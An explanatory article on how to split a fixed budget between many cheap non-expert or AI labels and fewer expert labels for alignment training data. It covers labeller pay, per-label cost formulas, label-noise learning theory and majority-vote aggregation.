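# Many Cheap Labels or Few Expert Labels: Dividing a Fixed Budget for AI Alignment Data

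## Who labels alignment data, and what does a label cost?

Developers use alignment data to make an AI model behave as people want. The data consists of example answers and judgments about which answers are right, safe or useful. A label is one recorded judgment on one item, such as "correct", a score out of five, or "answer A is better than answer B". Developers buy labels in large numbers from people whose knowledge and prices vary widely. An hour of a physician's time can cost as much as a full day from a rater with no medical training. Which purchase produces the better model depends on how labels are used in training and what each one actually costs.

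### What labels are for

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin thins the blood, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. In a good answer, the chatbot warns against the combination and refers the user to a pharmacist for an alternative.

A language model that has only learned to continue internet text may not answer a question at all. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which such a model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006, then moves on to senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. Training on demonstrations fixes most of this. For example, a pharmacist writes the answer the model should give, and the model learns to imitate it. A demonstration is a written answer rather than a judgment, but it is paid for from the same budget and often written by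 the same people.

For a preference comparison, the model writes two answers to the warfarin question, and a rater records which is better. Answer A says ibuprofen is fine if taken with food, while answer B warns about bleeding. The chipmaker Nvidia collected about 40,000 such comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

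A reward model is a second model that learns from these comparisons to score any answer. In the usual design, the probability that a rater prefers B to A is 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores, and training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. If B outscores A by 2 points, the model predicts an 88% chance that a rater picks B. If a rater wrongly picks A, the dangerous answer, the same training process raises A's score.

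In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of those answers, so the raters' mistakes reach the chatbot through the reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a reward model to check answers. The developer rewrites a question to have a short answer ("Does ibuprofen raise the bleeding risk of a patient on warfarin?"), stores the reference answer "yes", and has the program compare the model's answer with it. This suits mathematics and code, where a program can run the check millions of times for almost nothing. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, and if it is wrong, all correct answers to that question are penalised.

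Evaluation uses the same kinds of judgment on items the developer has kept out of training. The developer then uses the label on the warfarin question to measure the model instead of changing it.

### Who does the labelling

Non-expert raters have no qualification in the subject of the items they label, and developers often find them through crowdsourcing platforms. Experts have professional training or an advanced degree in that subject. The third source of labels is AI models, which developers can prompt to compare answers much as a person would. A "cheap label" is one from a non-expert or an AI model.

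According to Wang and colleagues, the early general-purpose public datasets, HH-RLHF in April 2022 and Open Assistant a year later, relied on crowd workers or volunteers with limited quality control. In late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, instead of human raters. Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset, from the same months, used human raters, but only those who had passed a training course and trial assignments. For the 2025 edition, Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science items and software engineering work experience for code items, though 46% of the items were still general.

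Commercial buyers made the same shift, for reasons the journalist Josh Dzieza explained in a March 2026 report for The Verge and New York magazine (reprinted in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. Software was the exception, because a program can test whether code runs. No such test existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies spent billions of dollars to have professionals write detailed grading criteria.

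Middlemen handle much of this work. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, now supplies professionals to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. In October 2025, Scale AI, an older data vendor, cut a team of contractors doing "generalist" work, Business Insider reported the following month. But one generalist project at Mercor employed thousands of people that autumn.

### Hourly pay

The most widely repeated pay figures are maximums. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Summaries such as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) brought these figures to a wider public. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the same three figures, so the two articles count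 as one piece of evidence, but it adds that the rates apply to particular openings. A February column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), has an even higher figure in its headline.

Ordinary offers are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms' own job boards and takes the median for each platform. The medians for the four weeks to 4 December 2026 were as follows.

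| Field | Reported maximum, per hour | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $400 (civil rights) | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine | $400 (radiology) | $37 | $180 |
| Software | $120 | $30 | $110 |

The radiology maximum comes from a May 2026 Mercor posting with a range of $180 to $400. In another posting, Mercor offered radiologists and pathologists $125 to $140, and it has advertised for corporate lawyers at $85 to $120. Pay can exceed the reported maxima. For coding roles, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* gives a median of $60 and a typical range that reaches $140, above Bloomberg's figure for engineers. Across all work, the median on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 in early December.

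The best-documented rate for generalists is a year old. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor closed a project that paid $21 an hour and offered its workers places on a similar one at $16. Two months earlier, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had said that the company paid $95 an hour on average while Scale and Surge paid about $30, though he has an obvious interest in that contrast. EconoTimes puts Mercor's average at $110 an hour for October 2026.

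These rates are all per paid hour, and workers may not get many paid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their conditions. The playwright in Longreads' extract from Dzieza's report, who earns $10,000 a month, is one of the lucky ones. A buyer of labels can still reasonably start from the advertised hourly rate.

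### From an hourly wage to a price per label

Labels take time, and someone usually checks them. A simple formula covers most of the cost:

price per label = (hourly wage × minutes ÷ 60) × (1 + review share) × (1 + vendor margin)

As an example, a non-expert might earn $16 an hour and an expert $110, Mercor's reported average. If review adds 25% to the labour cost and the vendor adds 40% on top of that, the total is 1.75 times the labour cost. Both percentages are guesses for illustration.

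| | Non-expert, quick item | Expert, same quick item | Expert, slow item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per label | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Labour | $0.80 | $5.50 | $110.00 |
| Price per label | $1.40 | $9.63 | $192.50 |
| Multiple of the non-expert price | 1 | 6.9 | 137.5 |

Three minutes is fairly quick for comparing two chatbot answers. An average item in the Nvidia data, including the preceding conversation and both responses, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. Simpler judgments are much faster. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about 10 seconds to rate a caption, which is about 4 cents of labour at $16 an hour.

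An expert label can take an hour or more. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real tasks in many occupations, specialists compared finished pieces of work like those a colleague might hand in, and each comparison took over an hour on average. On a quick item, an expert label costs about 7 times as much as a non-expert one because only the wages differ. If a slow item also takes 20 times as many minutes, the expert label costs nearly 140 times as much.

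Part of that gap comes from comparing different work. A non-expert who also spent an hour on the slow item would cost $28, and the ratio would fall to 7. Non-expert labels cost $1.40 because buyers give non-experts short tasks, or because the raters skim long ones. Whether a skimmed judgment of a legal brief has any value depends on its accuracy, which prices don't measure.

Some labeling jobs pay per task. aitrainer.work's *Radiologist Experts* lists a Mercor job at $45 per task, which buys about 20 minutes at the $125 to $140 an hour in the other radiology posting. Discarded labels also raise the cost of each label kept. Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed best on each item, so when five raters had judged an item, the developer paid for five labels and used three.

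Lambert estimates that in 2026 an AI preference label costs under one cent, while a human one costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports measured costs of $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 judgments for general-purpose language models. The price of the non-expert label in the table would buy at least 340 of these judgments. At such prices, money hardly limits the number of AI labels, so the case for paying humans depends on what AI judges get wrong. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that the companies with the strongest models were still hiring human specialists. They still are, and AITraining.jobs counted 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026.

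### The budget problem

Let C be the number of cheap labels that a developer buys, E the number of expert labels, and Q(C, E) the quality of the resulting model on whatever test the developer trusts. A cheap label costs p, an expert label costs k times as much, and the budget is B. The developer has to

maximise Q(C, E) subject to pC + kpE ≤ B.

One expert label costs as much as k cheap ones. The replacement ratio, R, is the number of cheap labels that would improve the model as much as one expert label. The next dollar should go to experts while R is above k and to cheap labels while it is below k. If R never changed, the best plan would be to spend everything on one kind. In practice, R may shift as labels of either kind accumulate, and then the best plan can be a mixture, at the point where R equals k.

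The price ratio k can be calculated from invoices. R is much harder to determine because it depends on the task, the kinds of mistakes raters make, and the model trained on their labels.

The worked examples from here on use illustrative numbers in which an expert label costs 25 times as much as a non-expert one, and experts mislabel 5% of items and non-experts 30%. No single study measured this combination, but it is plausible. At $16 an hour for non-experts and $110 for experts, a ratio of 25 means that an expert spends about 11 minutes on an item that takes a non-expert 3. The noise rate, written η, is the share of labels that are wrong, so η is 0.05 for experts and 0.30 for non-experts. Random guessing between two answers would give an η of 0.5.

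With $10,000, the developer can buy 10,000 non-expert labels at $1 each, of which about 7,000 will be right. The same money buys 400 expert labels, of which about 380 will be right. The developer can also split the budget, for example by buying 5,000 non-expert labels and 200 expert labels.

Every label needs an item to judge, and making the item can cost more than judging it. Mercor's radiologists write original problem sets and reference solutions as well as reviewing answers. One of Dzieza's interviewees, called Katya in the article, joined several hundred people who spent hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria. If every label needs a new item and an item costs $5 to make, a $1 cheap label costs $6 in total and a $25 expert label costs $30. The price ratio drops from 25 to 5, which makes experts look much better value than they do on fees alone.

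Experts are also scarce. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes tens of thousands of them on part-time contracts through Mercor, including a paediatrician who works 10 hours a week. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that the company paid out over $1.5 million a day in late 2025. At Foody's average of $95 an hour, that buys about 16,000 hours a day, or around half an hour for each of Mercor's roughly 30,000 contractors. The estimate is rough, and its inputs come from different months. Still, a developer who needs a rare specialty can use up the available expert hours before spending its whole budget.

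Labeling is slow when specialists are scarce. Fifty specialists working 10 hours a week, at an hour per comparison, produce 500 labels a week, so 10,000 labels would take them 20 weeks. Newer models come out in the meantime. Wang and colleagues picked chatbots that were popular in August 2024, when their annotation began, and released the dataset in March 2025, so its labels describe the faults of models that were by then at least seven months old.

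## How many noisy labels are worth one correct label?

The replacement ratio R has a definite value if raters make errors purely by chance. Real raters' errors aren't quite random, but this is the one case where the arithmetic is simple. Under this assumption, one expert label is worth about five non-expert labels but costs 25 times as much in the running example, so the cheap labels are better value.

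### Errors by coin toss

Suppose every item has one correct label out of two, as a preference comparison does, and random noise reverses each label with probability η before it reaches the developer. This probability is the same for every item, and each reversal is independent of the others. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model, which theorists call random classification noise. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. The searchers sometimes miss contraband, or find some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

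The noise rate has to stay below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above it a developer would do better to reverse them all.

Training could produce many candidate models, such as different possible reward models. If all labels were correct, the developer could throw out every candidate that disagreed with any label. But a single wrong label would eliminate the right candidate too. Angluin and Laird instead kept the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels.

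To see why that works, take a candidate that gets a share e of items wrong. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the candidate is wrong and the label is right, which happens on e(1 − η) of the items, or the candidate is right and the label is wrong, which happens on (1 − e)η of them. If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two options. Adding the two shares gives

observed error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

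With the illustrative noise rates, three candidates would look like this:

| True error | Observed error, expert labels (η = 0.05) | Observed error, non-expert labels (η = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 38% |

Noise raises every candidate's observed error and shrinks the differences between candidates, but it doesn't change their order. A developer with enough labels will therefore find the best candidate even if three labels in ten are wrong. As Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, this holds even if no candidate is perfect.

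With too few labels, chance can reverse the candidates' order. On 100 non-expert labels, a candidate's observed error typically differs from its expected value by almost 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4-point gap between the last two rows of the table. On 10,000 labels, the typical difference is about half a point.

The identity also offers a way to estimate the noise rate without an expert. If one candidate is perfect, its observed error is η, and no other candidate can be expected to do better. Angluin and Laird used this to build a procedure that first guesses that η is at most 25%, tests the guess against the lowest observed error, and raises it to 37.5%, 43.75% and so on until a guess passes. But if the best candidate is wrong on 10% of items, the lowest observed error on non-expert labels is 34%, and the developer will overestimate the noise rate.

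### How many labels are enough

Angluin and Laird also worked out how many labels make a lucky bad candidate unlikely. In Diochnos's version, it is enough that

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Here m is the number of labelled items, with one label each, |H| is the number of candidates in the set H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The developer wants a true error rate below ε and accepts a risk δ of not getting it, since any sample can be unlucky. η is the noise rate, or an upper limit on it if the exact rate is unknown. If H contains a perfect candidate and m is at least this large, the candidate with the fewest disagreements has a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

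For example, with 1,000 candidates, a target error of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, ln(2|H|/δ) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6, and the bound comes to 2,120 perfect labels, 2,617 expert labels or 13,246 non-expert labels. Increasing the number of candidates to a million would require only 65% more labels.

In the proof, a bad candidate is one with a true error of ε or more. Its expected observed error is at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the perfect candidate. If every candidate's observed error is less than half that gap from its expected value, no bad candidate can have the lowest observed error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that an average of m yes-or-no outcomes misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting t to half the gap makes this 2e^(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). If this is at most δ/|H| for each candidate, the chance that any candidate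 misses by that much is at most δ. Solving for m gives the bound.

Noise multiplies the gap between a good and a bad candidate by 1 − 2η. This factor is squared in (1 − 2η)² because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. At a noise rate of 30%, the gap is 0.4 times its noise-free width, and the developer needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels.

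A neural network has no finite list of candidates, because its settings vary continuously. Diochnos explains that a measure of the network's flexibility, usually the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, replaces ln|H|, while the noise factor stays. The flexibility term is the same for expert and non-expert labels, so it cancels when the developer compares them.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive the same factor in a different way. Training usually minimises a smooth penalty instead of counting disagreements. Correcting that penalty can keep random label errors from biasing it, but the correction makes each label's contribution more variable, by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². D noisy labels are therefore worth D(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

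### The special value of a perfect label

Far fewer than 2,120 labels are enough if the labels are perfect. A candidate that is wrong on at least 10% of items has at most a 0.9 probability of agreeing with one perfect label and at most a 0.9^m probability of agreeing with all m of them, which falls quickly as m grows. Angluin and Laird's account of the noise-free case gives a bound of (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), or 100 labels in the example. This bound grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the target error doubles the number of labels instead of quadrupling it.

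Most of the 132-fold difference between those 100 perfect labels and the 13,246 non-expert ones comes from a loose proof. Laird found a bound for noisy labels that also grows with 1/ε. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) uses bounds of this kind for both types of label: d log(1/δ)/ε for perfect labels, where d is the VC dimension, and the same expression divided by (1 − 2η)² for noisy ones. Constants aside, one perfect label is again worth 1/(1 − 2η)² noisy ones.

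The constants matter a little. A finer calculation uses the probability that at least half the labels are wrong among the items on which a bad candidate and the perfect one differ. The number of labels needed is then ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))), which reduces to the noise-free bound when η is zero. In the example, the developer needs 100 perfect labels, 176 expert labels or 1,187 non-expert labels. One expert label is therefore worth 6.8 non-expert ones, compared with 5.1 under the simple formula. The difference is larger when comparing perfect labels with expert ones. Under the simple formula, a perfect label is worth 1.2 expert labels, so a second check that removed an expert's last 5% of errors would justify at most a 23% higher price. Under the finer calculation, it could justify a 77% higher price.

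That premium exists only if some candidate makes no mistakes, because the developer can then use perfect labels to eliminate all the bad ones. When even the best candidate makes mistakes, which seems more realistic for judgments about chatbot answers, the developer has to compare error rates. The number of labels needed then generally grows with 1/ε², even if every label is correct, so the simple formula is the better guide.

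### From noise rates to prices

The simple formula gives the following costs of noise:

| Noise rate | Labels that match one perfect label | Labels that match one expert label (5% error) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 25 | 20 |
| 45% | 100 | 81 |

The last column is the replacement ratio. For experts with noise rate η_E and non-experts with noise rate η_C,

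R = (1 − 2η_E)² / (1 − 2η_C)² = 0.81 / 0.16 ≈ 5.

When an expert label costs 25 times as much as a non-expert label, non-expert labels are much the better buy. The $10,000 budget buys 10,000 non-expert labels, worth 1,600 perfect ones, or 400 expert labels, worth 324. Splitting the budget evenly buys 5,000 non-expert and 200 expert labels, worth 962 perfect labels at best, or about 914 if training gives every label the same weight. Because R is constant in this model, a mixture is never worth more than spending the whole budget on the better type of label.

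The two purchases are equally good when R equals the price ratio k, which happens at

η_C = ½ (1 − (1 − 2η_E)/√k).

For k = 25 this is ½(1 − 0.9/5) = 0.41. Non-experts remain the better buy until they get 41% of items wrong, not far from tossing a coin. (The finer calculation puts the limit at 39%.)

At the earlier price ratio of 6.9 for a quick item, the limit on non-expert error is 33%, so non-experts with 30% error would still be the better value, but only slightly. For the slow item, whose price ratio is nearly 140, the limit rises to 46%.

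A developer should be wary of relying on a limit so close to 50%, because a label's value falls toward zero as its error rate approaches that point. Matching one perfect label takes 156 labels with 46% error, 625 with 48% error, and 2,500 with 49% error. Telling 46% from 48% is also expensive, because even with 2,500 checked labels, the estimated error rate has a standard error of one percentage point.

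More accurate non-expert labels, however, are worth paying for. A label with 20% error carries 2.25 times as much information as one with 30%, so a developer who can reduce error from 30% to 20% by doubling the pay, through better raters or more time per item, should do so.

### When the items cost money too

So far, items have been free. If every label needs a new item that costs f, and a non-expert label costs p, the price ratio falls from k to (kp + f)/(p + f), and the break-even becomes

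η_C = ½ (1 − (1 − 2η_E) × √((p + f)/(kp + f))).

With labels at $1 and $25, the effect is large:

| Cost of an item | Effective price ratio | Noise rate at which non-experts stop winning |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25 | 41% |
| $1 | 13 | 38% |
| $5 | 5 | 30% |
| $20 | 2.1 | 19% |
| $100 | 1.2 | 10% |

If each item costs $5 before labeling, $10,000 buys 1,667 items with non-expert labels, worth 267 perfect ones, or 333 items with expert labels, worth 270. The two options are practically equal, whereas with free items the non-expert labels were worth five times as much. At $20 per item, non-expert labels with 30% error are clearly the worse choice. The item cost f is close to zero for users' real questions, which a company already has in its logs. If the developer has a fixed number of items and can't get more at any price, the more accurate labels are the better choice as long as the budget covers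 every item. The calculation assumes one label per item, but when items are expensive, a developer might also buy several cheap labels for each.

### Tests on neural networks

None of this proves that neural networks trained in the ordinary way behave like an ideal chooser among candidates. In 2017, their accuracy after training on noisy labels was still surprising. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on a mixture of correctly and randomly labelled pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels in that mixture were correct, compared with about 10 from guessing among the ten digits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

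Rolnick and colleagues offer an explanation close to the coin-toss argument. Networks learn by small adjustments, each averaged over a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point the same way and add up. In line with this, larger batches made the networks more robust to label noise.

Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean labels these networks needed rose slightly faster than linearly with the ratio of noisy to clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000.

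The square law implies almost exactly this. With α random labels per clean one, a label's edge over chance is 1/(1 + α), which corresponds to 1 − 2η. If there are n clean labels, all n(1 + α) labels together are worth n(1 + α)/(1 + α)², or n/(1 + α), clean labels. To keep that constant, n must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from 10 random labels per clean one to 50 should therefore multiply the number of clean labels needed by 51/11, or 4.6, and the measured figure was 5. So "robust" in the title means that the networks could learn from such data at all. Clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones, and the researchers still needed a correctly labelled test set to measure how well the networks did.

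Khan and Misri (2026) measured the exchange rate directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a small language model to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket, and recorded how accuracy grew with the number of clean training examples. Then they gave 20% of the examples random wrong labels and checked how many clean examples would have produced the same accuracy. The full set of 2,818 noisy examples was worth about 1,098 clean ones, or 0.39 clean examples each. With half the set, each noisy example was worth 0.34 clean ones. The formula gives (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

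That agreement is partly luck. The figures come from single training runs, and most of the tasks had more than two options, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. At 40% noise, the formula would make each noisy example worth 0.04 clean ones, but the model reached 78.1% accuracy, about what 440 clean examples achieve, which makes each noisy example worth 0.16. With twelve options, a correct label that appears 60% of the time is still far more common than any single wrong one, whereas with two options, 60% is close to guessing. The table above therefore undervalues labels from non-experts who choose among many categories, but it is right for a choice between answer A and answer B.

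Random errors in training text do less harm than reversed labels. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on web text after replacing half the words, or fragments of words, in some of the samples with random ones. They concluded that the models were more robust than theories of effective sample size suggest, but their fitted exponents need converting before they can be compared with those theories. After conversion, data with 30% of its samples corrupted was worth about 70% as much as clean data, so the bad samples were roughly useless but did little further harm. A reversed label does more harm because it cancels a correct one. If 30% of the labels in a set of preference comparisons are reversed at random, 16% of the set's value remains.

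### What the ratio takes for granted

The most important assumption is that errors are random. If raters are more likely to mislabel some items than others, the ranking of candidates can change. Angluin and Laird gave an example in which the wrong rule fits the labels better than the right one. In a milder test, Khan and Misri changed the wrong labels in each class to the one option that their model most easily confused with the right answer. The error rate stayed at 20%, but each noisy example was worth only 0.16 clean ones instead of 0.39.

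Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, compared few clean labels with many flawed ones by training models to mark burned land on satellite images. One training set had accurate outlines for a quarter of the images, and the other had outlines for all of them, which the researchers had deliberately made blocky. When the distortion was severe, models trained on the clean quarter scored 14 points higher on a measure of overlap with the true burned area. When it was milder, they scored lower than models trained on the full set. So there was a break-even point here as well, but (1 − 2η)² can't locate it, because the formula assumes independent errors and errors along an outline are far from independent.

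The formula also uses a single noise rate for all non-experts. In Heinecke and Reyzin's model, each worker has a separate rate, and a developer who hands out items at random can put the average into the formula. But the average can hide large differences between raters. Suppose half the raters err on 10% of items and the other half guess, so that the average is 30%. A label from a randomly chosen rater is then worth 0.16 perfect labels, while one from the competent half is worth 0.64. A developer who could tell the two halves apart would get four times as much for the same money by hiring only the competent half, and could double the value of labels already bought by discarding the guessers' labels.

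The coin-flip model also assumes that a correct label exists. That is reasonable for the warfarin question. But when two competent pharmacists would prefer different answers, it is unclear what a 5% error rate for experts would mean, let alone a 30% rate for everyone else.

Lastly, the bound applies to the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels, and training may not find it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding this candidate is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple kinds of rule. Neural networks are trained by gradual adjustment, which does not guarantee the best fit. The MNIST results suggest that they can come close enough for the square law to hold roughly, at least for small image classifiers trained from scratch.

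## Should cheap labels be repeated on one item or spread over many?

So far, every item has had one label. Many developers buy several per item instead, as Nvidia did when three to five raters judged each pair of answers. Repetition makes an item's final label more accurate, but a developer who buys three labels for one item leaves two others unlabelled. Spreading labels over many items is usually better if the items are free, but repeating them is better once an item costs about as much as a label.

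### What a vote is worth

If three non-experts are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

The vote's noise rate is therefore 21.6%. By the measure (1 − 2η)², the voted label carries as much information as 0.32 perfect labels. Three single labels on three different items carry 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, so voting loses a third of the information the developer paid for.

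Some of that loss comes from ignoring how the vote split. The three raters are unanimous on 37% of items, and on those they are right 93% of the time. On the other 63% they split two to one, and the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single rater. Giving unanimous labels more weight in training raises the value of the three labels from 0.32 to 0.37. The loss grows with the number of raters. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) analyses a model in which raters err more often on close calls, and finds that voting among m raters inflates the variance of the result by a factor that grows with √m, compared with training on all m labels separately.

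### When items cost money

The comparison changes if a developer has to pay for each new item. With n non-expert labels at $1 each on an item that costs f, a budget of $10,000 covers 10,000/(f + n) items. Multiplying by the information in each voted label gives the value of the whole purchase, in perfect labels:

| Labels per item | Accuracy of the vote | Free items | $1 items | $5 items | $20 items |
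|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 non-expert | 70.0% | 1,600 | 800 | 267 | 76 |
| 3 non-experts | 78.4% | 1,075 | 807 | 403 | 140 |
| 5 non-experts | 83.7% | 908 | 757 | 454 | 182 |
| 7 non-experts | 87.4% | 799 | 699 | 466 | 207 |
| 15 non-experts | 95.0% | 540 | 506 | 405 | 231 |
| 1 expert | 95.0% | 324 | 312 | 270 | 180 |

Three labels per item are better than one once the item itself costs $0.97, or $0.52 if training takes account of how the labels split. Five are better than three once it costs $1.91. AI labels cost so little that almost any item costs more than its label, so by the same reasoning it is better to ask several models about each item, provided that they make different mistakes.

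With one label per item, experts and non-experts were tied at an item cost of $5. But in the last two rows, fifteen non-experts together are as accurate as one expert and cost $15 instead of $25, so on these numbers a developer should never hire the expert, whatever the items cost. That conclusion depends entirely on the non-experts making independent errors. If most non-experts believe that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe for a patient on warfarin, fifteen of them will agree on the wrong answer.

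In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested this trade-off by training decision trees, which classify an item through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 12 two-class datasets with some labels reversed. With 40% of labels reversed and an item costing three times as much as a label, taking the majority vote of five labels per item beat using single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth. This is consistent with the square law, under which five votes are worth 1.7 times as much per dollar as a single label in that setting.

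When items were free, their results were mixed. On a dataset of mushrooms with 20% noise, a developer who started with 50 items did better by labelling new ones. With 40% noise and 100 starting items, adding labels to the old items worked better, which the square law does not predict at any noise rate. A likely reason is that the learner, a decision tree, can grow a separate branch to fit a mislabelled item, so it benefits less from a large, noisy dataset than an ideal learner would.

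### Grading raters without an answer key

Voting also wastes information when some raters are better than others. Sheng and colleagues worked out the case of three raters with different accuracies. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. The developer would do better to use only the best rater's labels.

A developer who knew the three accuracies could weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The weights would be 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, so the best rater would outvote the other two combined. Usually the developer doesn't know the accuracies, because measuring them directly requires the correct answers the developer is trying to buy.

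But raters' agreement with each other reveals a lot. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors and two options,

agreement rate = ½ (1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)).

In the example, the 60% and 70% raters agree on 54% of items, the 60% and 80% raters on 56%, and the 70% and 80% raters on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24. For the best rater, (2p − 1)² is then 0.12 × 0.24 / 0.08 = 0.36, so the developer can work out that p, the rater's accuracy, is 0.8 without knowing any correct answers. The developer does have to assume that raters are generally better than chance, because three raters who were right 40%, 30% and 20% of the time would produce the same agreement rates.

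Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the general method, which they designed for errors in patient records. It starts by taking the majority vote on each item as the provisional answer, then uses those answers to estimate a table for each rater, showing how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the tables record errors separately for each class, the method can account for a rater who spots every dangerous answer but also flags many safe ones.

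Their data came from anaesthetists who had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same ratings. Their fit left almost no doubt about the right category for 40 of the patients, and most of the anaesthetists' errors were off by one point.

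How much weighting the raters improves on a plain vote depends on who they are. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) reports that, on artificially mislabelled photographs, Dawid–Skene-style estimation often left fewer wrong labels than voting. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models by simple majority, citing studies in which voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. These findings are compatible because weights can improve little when all the raters are about equally good, and estimating them adds errors of its own. Weighting can help more with preference data, since annotators vary and often disagree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of error rates for each annotator before training on their comparisons.

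### How many labels a target error requires

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many labels per item a developer needs to keep the share of wrong final answers below a target ε. They described a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its raters, where p is the probability that a rater labels an item correctly. Since a rater's error rate η is 1 − p, q is the average of the familiar information measure (1 − 2η)². They proved that, for the worst mix of raters with a given q, the number of labels per item must grow in proportion to (1/q) ln(1/ε), and that their method needs only a constant multiple of that. Majority voting can need a number that grows with 1/q².

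A crowd in which 16% of raters are always right and the rest guess shows where the difference comes from. Its q is 0.16, the same as for a crowd in which everyone is right 70% of the time. A developer who could identify the guessers would make a mistake only when an item had no reliable rater, and then half the time. With ℓ labels per item, the error is ½ × 0.84^ℓ, which falls below 5% at 14 labels. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 13 more labels. A majority vote counts the guessers too, so each vote is right just 58% of the time, and reaching the same 5% takes about 100 labels. In the uniform crowd, a majority vote needs only 15 labels because all raters are equally reliable.

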